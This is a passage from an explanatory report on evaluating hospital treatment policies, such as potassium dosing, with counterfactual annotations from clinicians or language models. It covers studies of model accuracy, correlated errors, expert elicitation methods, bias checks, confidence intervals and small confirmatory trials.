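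*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) reviews models that simulate patients. It lists how doctors choose treatments as one reason why predictions under two treatments may differ even if the treatments don't cause the difference. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-3.5 to predict what a loan would have returned at another interest rate. It likewise distinguishes the best model for prediction from the best one for counterfactuals.

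Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested the inference using a randomised experiment whose true effects were known. In the experiment, 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate-related interventions or none. Three language models predicted each person's beliefs, policy support and actions from a personal profile. Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two regression models fitted to data from the experiment.

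| Average error, in points out of 100 | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting individual responses | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Predicting the interventions' average effects | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models predicted individuals nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors on the effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

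Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best predicted the outcomes of people who had received no intervention. This made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of people's actions, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A different prompt, which asked the models to reason from a psychological theory, made the estimates more accurate in eight of the nine, but selecting prompts by individual accuracy would usually not have picked it. A hospital that tunes its prompts on recorded doses takes the same risk.

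The models were small and fairly old, and the effect of a message on someone's behaviour is probably much harder to predict than the effect of potassium on a blood test. The models did better on beliefs and policy support than on actions. So although the study shows that good predictions of recorded outcomes are not enough to establish that *APRIL*'s annotations are right, it doesn't show that they are wrong.

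### Newer models

*APRIL*'s models date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores probably understate what current models can do. *EHRWorld* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted test results and vital signs after the treatments patients actually received, using 579 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV.

When GPT-5.2 had the patient's true history up to each step, 78.9% of its numerical predictions were within 25% of the real value. When it had to build on its own earlier predictions for the whole stay, the figure fell to 67.4%. For a smaller model that the researchers trained on hospital records, the figure fell less, from 80.6% to 71.6%. This loss of accuracy matters for policies that involve several decisions, because each annotation is then a prediction of everything that follows.

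A 25% margin is generous for potassium, since any estimate from 3 to 5 would count as correct when the true reading is 4. The models also received diagnoses from the discharge summary, which a doctor treating the patient would not have had. Mu and colleagues leave comparisons of alternative treatments to later work.

*Future Querying* (Willems, Butterworth and colleagues, 2026) asked models open questions about what would happen to patients next, based on notes from the same hospital. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 scored above 50%, and only narrowly. Nobody would score 100%, because several answers to such questions can be plausible. The researchers had no clinicians' scores for comparison, and they left counterfactual questions to future work.

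Both studies found that models adapted for medicine often did worse than general ones. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a medical model will annotate better.

### Would several models correct each other?

A panel of clinicians can reduce random error if its members make different mistakes. The same would be true of a panel of models, but their mistakes tend to coincide. If $k$ annotators have errors of equal size and each pair's errors have correlation $r$, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as averaging

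$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent annotators would.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this formula to nine language models that classified 1,000 test items. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests shared training data as one cause. These figures overstate how much the models share mistakes. Three forecasters who all correctly give an event a 50% chance have made no mistake, but they will all be off by 50 points in the same direction whatever happens.

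Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. None of these three studies concerns predictions about treatments, but *APRIL*'s results are consistent with their findings. Averaging the potassium annotations from o1 and o3-mini gave worse estimates than o1 alone. Pooling them nearly doubled the number of annotations but gave no improvement over a single source.

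Clinicians share errors too. Most of the doctors surveyed by Morgan and colleagues overestimated the same treatments, and clinicians learn from many of the same textbooks as the models. A mixed panel of models and clinicians would help if the two erred in different directions, but nobody has measured whether they do. Models can also miss things that local staff notice. The untrained model, for example, missed most of the milestones in the homelessness charity's casenotes.

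### Clinicians and models on the same questions

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have asked clinicians and language models the same counterfactual questions about treatment. Mandyam and colleagues did not collect clinicians' predictions for *APRIL*, and Xiang and colleagues left human annotations in real-world experiments to future work.

The closest comparisons between language models and people concern real outcomes rather than counterfactual ones. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) studied patients with bleeding from a burst artery in the brain, who often suffer further brain damage days later. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists predicted this complication from the same data at three points in each patient's first five days. In the 201 patients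 with a clear outcome, the model's AUROC was 0.703 to 0.747 and the specialists' was 0.712 to 0.764.

The model met the researchers' standard of being no more than 0.10 worse than the specialists, but that is a wide margin when the scores are only 0.20 to 0.26 above chance. When the researchers put the model's and the specialists' answers on an equally fine scale, the model no longer clearly met the standard on the first day. About a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong, so an analyst couldn't rely on its confidence to pick out the good annotations. Its answers hardly changed when the researchers repeated the questions, so asking it again would add little evidence.

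The cardiac arrest panel's 4,381 estimates would allow a direct comparison between a model and experts on counterfactual questions. This would measure only their agreement, since nobody knows which of those patients would have recovered. A randomised trial could test accuracy because it assigns treatments by chance, so the average outcome in one group shows how the other group would have fared, on average, with the same treatment. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) already combines models' counterfactual predictions with trial data. Because the researchers set the treatment probabilities themselves, they can use real outcomes to correct the predictions without guessing how doctors choose treatments.

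## What safeguards should such an evaluation have?

A hospital can't check most annotations against real outcomes, so it has to design the evaluation to expose errors and limit their harm. Tang and Wiens leave open how to word the questions and how to judge the answers. Many useful methods come from fields such as food safety, ecology and climate science, where researchers regularly rely on experts' estimates of things they can't measure.

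### Use up the records first

Parbhoo and colleagues advise evaluators to begin by stating exactly what they want to estimate. For a dosing rule, this is usually the average outcome for new patients under the rule, and evaluators should also specify which patients and which outcome they mean.

The next step is to test the rule on past data without annotations. The evaluator can look for recommendations that no clinician would accept, such as potassium for a patient whose level is already high, and estimate the rule's value wherever the records cover its actions. Only a rule that passes these checks should go on to annotation, as Tang and Wiens advise. Otherwise, optimistic annotations could make up for poor results in the records.

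If the hospital has tried many rules on the same records, the one that looks best may do so only by chance. If 20 rules are equally good and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.03, the highest estimate will be about 0.06 too high on average. Setting some records aside for the final evaluation avoids this problem.

A rule can pass these checks and still be dangerous if it uses doses that staff rarely or never give. The evaluator should therefore list, for each kind of patient, how often staff took each action the rule would take. *APRIL* (Mandyam and colleagues) recommends using annotations where analysts know of such gaps.

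### Write a question with only one meaning

"Would 40 mEq have been better?" is a bad question because two clinicians could answer it differently while agreeing about everything that would happen. A better version is:

> Imagine 100 patients with this chart. Each receives 40 mEq of intravenous potassium over four hours, starting now, and staff then follow the usual protocol. How many will have a potassium level between 3.5 and 5.0 two hours after the infusion ends?

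The question is about 100 patients because policy value is an average. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of treatment for a childbirth injury, similarly asked experts for quantities that someone could in principle observe, such as the rate of long-term disability in a given group of patients. The question's time limit has to match the one in the records, because a clinician who is thinking about tomorrow morning's blood test could predict it perfectly and still give a biased annotation.

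Annotators should also answer for each dose separately, because the clinicians in Morgan and colleagues' survey did badly when they estimated a treatment's benefit directly.

The words "staff then follow the usual protocol" matter little for a blood test two hours later, but a lot if the outcome is survival to discharge. With several decisions in a row, the hospital can't describe the new rule's later care without revealing the rule. It can instead ask about usual care and apply Tang and Wiens's correction. It could also describe several protocols for later care without saying which is new, but this multiplies the number of questions.

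A long chain of decisions remains hard to predict even with clear wording. Tang and Wiens suggest studying whether annotators' accuracy depends on how far ahead they must look, how random the outcome is and how often staff take the action.

### Hide the policy and the outcome

Annotators should see the chart only as it stood when staff made the decision. Knowing how a case ended can distort their estimates, as it did for the Dutch doctors described earlier. Later notes and discharge summaries can reveal the outcome, so the hospital has to remove them.

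Annotators should not know what the new rule recommends either. The four physicians in *CLR-voyance* (2026), a study of AI support for hospital doctors, had not seen the outputs of the models under evaluation. A hospital can go further by asking about every dose in random order, so that the questions don't reveal which dose the rule recommends. With five possible doses, however, this means up to five questions per patient instead of one.

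The hospital should also hide the dose the patient received, because otherwise annotators could tell which questions have known answers. Hiding it should do no harm if the chart contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, an assumption the estimator already relies on.

Blinding can still fail if clinicians remember a patient. Annotators from another hospital wouldn't, but they may know less about local care.

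### Ask for probabilities and keep the answers separate

Asking annotators for a probability avoids a bias that yes-or-no answers can introduce. If every clinician believes that a dose works for 60% of similar patients but has to answer yes or no, they may all sensibly say yes, and the average annotation will be 100%.

If the outcome depends on a measurement, the hospital can ask clinicians to predict the measurement instead, but it needs a range from them as well as a best guess. For example, a clinician might expect a potassium level of 4.4 and be 90% sure that it will fall between 3.6 and 5.2. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that the level will be within the target range of 3.5 to 5.0 is about 86%. An analyst who scored only the best guess would record success as certain, because 4.4 is within the target range.

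*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). Each expert studies the question and privately gives a best estimate, upper and lower bounds, and reasons. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss why they differ and consider why they might be wrong. Each privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst uses a formula to combine the second estimates.

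*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for people who run rare-disease trials, recommends first demonstrating the process with an example question. It also recommends plotting the answers anonymously, so that senior doctors have less influence over the others. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* notes that experts can do much of the work remotely, which keeps costs down.

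Some evidence suggests that this procedure improves accuracy. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, cites a study in which the procedure led to accurate predictions about which research findings would replicate. Those predictions could be checked against real outcomes, though, so the study doesn't show that people are good at judging treatments that weren't given.

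Much of the other evidence concerns agreement. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* used the procedure to estimate how land use affects African wildlife. After discussion, the standard error fell for 85% of the experts' vertebrate scores and 88% of their plant scores. Some of the drop presumably came from clearing up misunderstandings about the questions, which is useful, but a group can also converge on a wrong answer.

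Requiring a consensus is riskier. A review of health economics, *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, reports that consensus tends to produce overconfident estimates. In one pilot study, consensus led to an estimated median healing time longer than the estimated time for 70% of patients to heal, which is impossible.

The hospital should keep every annotator's answers from before and after the group discussion. The analyst can then see whether the result depends on one person and how far the discussion changed the answers. Answers given after a discussion aren't independent, so the earlier ones are a better guide to how much the annotators disagree. Discussing thousands of questions would take too long, but annotators could discuss a few dozen cases together before working alone.

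An evaluation could give more weight to annotators who do well on test questions. The Classical Model, a widely used method of combining experts' estimates, does this. According to *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, it scores experts on questions that are closely related to the real ones but have answers the researchers know or will soon learn.

*A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* describes a test of this method by Eggstaff and colleagues, who used data from 62 elicitation studies. They set the weights using some of the test questions in each study and checked them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Hanea and colleagues say that such tests favour weighting by performance, but that all of them concern measurable quantities rather than probabilities of events. Judging someone's probabilities takes many more test questions,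 because a doctor who gives a treatment a 70% chance of working hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it fails.

Hanea and colleagues also tried weights based on other signs of good judgement, such as the reasons experts gave and their willingness to change their minds. Most of these methods were more accurate than the simple average, but most differed very little from one another. Equal weights are a reasonable default for a hospital without hundreds of test questions.

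### Include questions with known answers

Test questions are more useful for measuring the annotators' shared bias. The hospital mixes in questions, in the same format as the rest, about doses that patients actually received, and compares the answers with what happened. The average difference between answer and outcome estimates the bias. The spread of answers for each kind of patient shows how noisy the annotations are.

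*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal test question as one whose answer is unknown when it is asked but becomes known later. A hospital could ask about patients it is treating this week, so that the chart can't reveal the outcome. Annotators can know that some questions are tests, as long as they can't tell which ones. In a related study, *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, the facilitators told experts that the purpose was to look for systematic tendencies in their judgements.

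According to that study, the Classical Model typically uses eight to fifteen test questions, which is far too few to measure a small bias in success rates. If a treatment works for 60% of patients, the average difference between probability answers and yes-or-no outcomes has a margin of error of up to about 0.10 with 100 patients and 0.05 with 400. Asking more annotators about the same patients hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the outcomes.

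Test questions can also miss the errors that matter most. Suppose staff give 40 mEq to 10% of patients, and clinicians overrate that dose by 0.20 but judge the others correctly. Across 400 randomly chosen test questions, the average error will be only about 0.02, so the evaluator should report the bias for each dose. But only about 40 of those questions will concern 40 mEq, so the margin of error for that dose will be about 0.15.

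More test questions about rare doses would help until the hospital ran out of patients who had received them. In the pilot for their education experiment, Xiang and colleagues used 20 real rewards for every combination of situation and action, or 20,000 in all. They could generate these rewards by simulation, but a hospital can't.

If staff have never given a dose, the records contain no test questions about it. Results from another hospital or a published trial could fill some of the gap if the patients are similar. Otherwise the evaluator has to assume that people who judge familiar doses well also judge unfamiliar ones well, and that assumption may be as unsafe to make about clinicians as about language models.

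### Record refusals and the reasons for them

*CLR-voyance* instructed its physicians to skip any case they felt underqualified to judge. Allowing this is sensible because a forced guess looks just like an informed answer in the data. The form should also ask why the annotator skipped the case. If the case is outside their specialty, the hospital can send it to someone else. If the chart lacks something important, it may be possible to add it.

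If nobody has enough experience with the dose to answer, expert opinion can't settle the question, and weighting the other answers by the inverse of the answer rate won't supply the missing knowledge. The reasons experts give for not answering may also be incomplete or untrue, especially if the true reason would embarrass a colleague.

The evaluator should calculate the estimate twice, first counting every question the annotators refused to answer as a failure, then counting them all as successes. If annotations carry 75% of the weight and annotators refuse 10% of the questions at random, the two estimates will differ by about 0.075, which could be more than the new rule's apparent benefit.

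### Find the error that would erase the gain

Suppose current practice brings 60% of patients into range, and the estimate for the new rule is 66%. The estimator gets 75% of its information from annotations. Since the bias in the estimate is the annotation bias multiplied by this share, the smallest uniform overrating that would erase the gain is

$$e^*=\frac{\hat v(\pi_e)-v(\pi_b)}{\text{share from annotations}}=\frac{0.66-0.60}{0.75}=0.08.$$

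If annotators say 68% when the truth is 60%, the new rule may be no better than the old one. Evaluators don't need to know the annotators' real bias to calculate how large an error could erase the new rule's advantage, so clinicians can discuss whether an error of that size is plausible.

The evaluator can then compare the break-even error of 0.08 with the annotators' bias on the test questions. Suppose their answers were 0.03 too high on average. With 100 test questions, the 95% confidence interval for the bias would run from about −0.07 to 0.13, so the bias could easily exceed 0.08. With 400 questions, the interval would run from about −0.02 to just under 0.08, which barely rules out the break-even error.

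Random error in the policy estimate makes the test stricter. If chance could account for 0.02 of the gain, an overrating of about 0.05 would be enough to erase the rest.

The errors may also differ between doses. Suppose staff give 10 mEq to half of patients and 20 mEq to the other half, while the new rule would give 20 mEq to half and 40 mEq to half. With equal weights and full annotation, the 75% breaks down like this:

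| Dose | Share of the new rule's choices | Share of evidence from annotations | Weight of annotations in the estimate | Overrating of this dose alone that erases the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mEq | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.24 |
| 40 mEq | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0.12 |
| Both | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0.08 |

The test questions can cover only 10 and 20 mEq. Even if the answers show no bias at those doses, the gain still depends on clinicians not overrating 40 mEq by more than 0.12, and the records can't show whether they overrate it by that much.

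### Report the result with and without annotations

The published results should include a table like this, because readers can't tell from a single figure of 66% how much of the estimate is opinion. They also need to see what can be learned from the records without annotations.

Suppose 20 mEq brought 62% of patients into range. The records alone then show that the new rule's success rate is 31% (0.5 × 62%) plus half the success rate of 40 mEq, so it could be anywhere from 31% to 81%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting the 31% that ordinary importance weighting would give. Evaluators can also ask clinicians a clearer question, whether 40 mEq works for more than 58% of patients, because the new rule beats current practice only if it does.

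For doses that staff do give, the report should show the recorded success rate beside the average annotation. If 20 mEq worked for 62% of the patients who received it and the annotators' average is 75%, either the annotators are too optimistic or those patients differed from the ones who did not receive it. If the two figures are close, that is reassuring about the annotations for that dose, but not for other doses.

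### Why an ordinary confidence interval misleads

An ordinary confidence interval accounts for random error but not for the annotators' shared bias. The next table assumes that annotators overrate every dose by 0.08. The new rule's true value is then 0.60, which means it offers no benefit, but the estimates average 0.66. Each record contributes a standard deviation of about one third.

| Number of records | Typical 95% interval | How often such intervals contain the true value |
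|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 56% |
| 400 | 0.63 to 0.69 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.64 to 0.68 | Almost never |

More data makes the hospital more confident in the wrong answer.

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to calculate intervals that allow for imperfect additional data. The additional data in that paper were patient histories simulated from a fitted model, but human answers pose the same problem.

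The method for a policy's overall value, DR-PPI, splits the real records in half and fits the simulator to one half. The simulator generates $N_f$ histories under the new policy, and their average total reward is a first estimate. The other half of the records, of size $n/2$, then corrects it:

$$\hat V=\frac1{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f}\tilde J_i+\frac1{n/2}\sum_{j=1}^{n/2}\Big[\rho_jJ_j-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\tilde J_{j,m}\Big].$$

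Here $J_j$ is real patient $j$'s total reward, $\rho_j$ is the importance weight for that patient's whole history, and the $\tilde J$ are rewards from simulated histories. The last sum averages $M$ simulations that start from the same condition as patient $j$. If the simulator overestimates rewards, the error appears in both parts and cancels on average. The analyst swaps the halves, repeats the calculation and averages the two estimates. The interval's width depends on how much the simulated rewards and the corrections vary.

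The other method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for patients who start in a particular condition. It measures how much real and simulated rewards differ, weights those differences to reflect the new policy, and adds the resulting range to the simulator's estimate.

Both methods assume that the records cover every action the new policy might take, that the importance weights are bounded and that the analyst knows the behaviour policy. DR-PPI's guarantee also holds only as the numbers of real and simulated histories become large. In tests on three simulators and a set of hospital potassium records, 92–98% of the intervals contained the true value, against a target of 95%. Each figure comes from only 25 or 50 repetitions, so the differences from 95% could be due to chance.

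The intervals were less reliable when the behaviour probabilities were wrong. Mandyam and colleagues tested this in a stock-control simulator with 11 actions, each with a true probability of about 9%. They raised the estimated probability of five actions and lowered that of five others by the same amount.

| Error in each probability (percentage points) | DR-PPI intervals containing the truth | CP-Gen intervals containing the truth |
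|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 92% |
| 1 | 90% | 84% |
| 2 | 82% | 84% |
| 3 | 72% | 80% |

An error of 3 points is large, but a hospital could make one for an uncommon dose.

The potassium test shows that a narrow interval can be misleading. As in *APRIL*, the researchers used low-dose patients' records to evaluate the dosing of high-dose patients, whose average reward was 0.746. Adding simulated histories to the records and applying importance weighting gave an interval from 0.711 to 0.719, which misses the true value. DR-PPI gave an interval from 0.29 to 1.48, which contains the true value but is too wide to help choose between policies.

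The interval was also no narrower than the one from importance weighting with real records alone. In the formula, $\rho_j$ multiplies the patient's whole reward, whereas in the ordinary doubly robust estimator the weight multiplies only the model's error. Large weights therefore cause a lot of variation even if the simulator is good.

For one-step decisions, an analyst can apply the same principle to human answers by using the reward-model-only estimator. If the conditions that make this estimator unbiased hold, an ordinary confidence interval around its estimate is valid in large samples, even if the annotations are biased. Neither approach works for a dose that staff have never given.

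The evaluator then has to state how large a bias seems possible and widen the interval to match. In the running example with 1,000 records, random error adds 0.02 on each side. If the annotation bias could be as large as 0.05 in either direction, it adds another 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04, and the interval becomes roughly 0.60 to 0.72. The interval is only as reliable as the assumed limit of 0.05, but readers can see that assumption and try another.

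### Test the predictions in a small trial

If the new rule still looks better after these checks, the hospital can test it on a limited number of patients. It should record the annotators' predictions before the trial starts so that nobody can reinterpret them afterwards. The hospital can then compare their predictions about the previously untried dose with the trial's results.

If everything else in the example is well established, the main uncertainty is whether 40 mEq works for more than 58% of the patients who would receive it, which is the break-even rate. If the true rate is 70%, about 100 patients on that dose would give an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 58%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Comparing the two rules as a whole, with rates of 60% and 66%, would take about 800 patients in each group.

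The smaller trial depends more on the old records, so the hospital should randomly assign some patients to the current dose to check that nothing else has changed. With random assignment, the hospital also knows the probability of each dose, which makes these records far more useful for evaluating other rules later.

A hospital could start with low-risk patients, check their potassium often and agree in advance on the results that would stop the trial. It should include higher-risk patients only after the first group does well, and check their results separately, because clinicians may judge the effect of 40 mEq of potassium correctly for patients with healthy kidneys but not for those with failing kidneys.

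A trial this small can't rule out rare harms. If 40 mEq caused a dangerous heart rhythm in 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no cases among 100. The hospital therefore has to keep monitoring as it extends the rule to more patients. If 40 mEq works much less often than the annotators predicted, the hospital should also recalculate any other estimates that rely on their answers about that dose.
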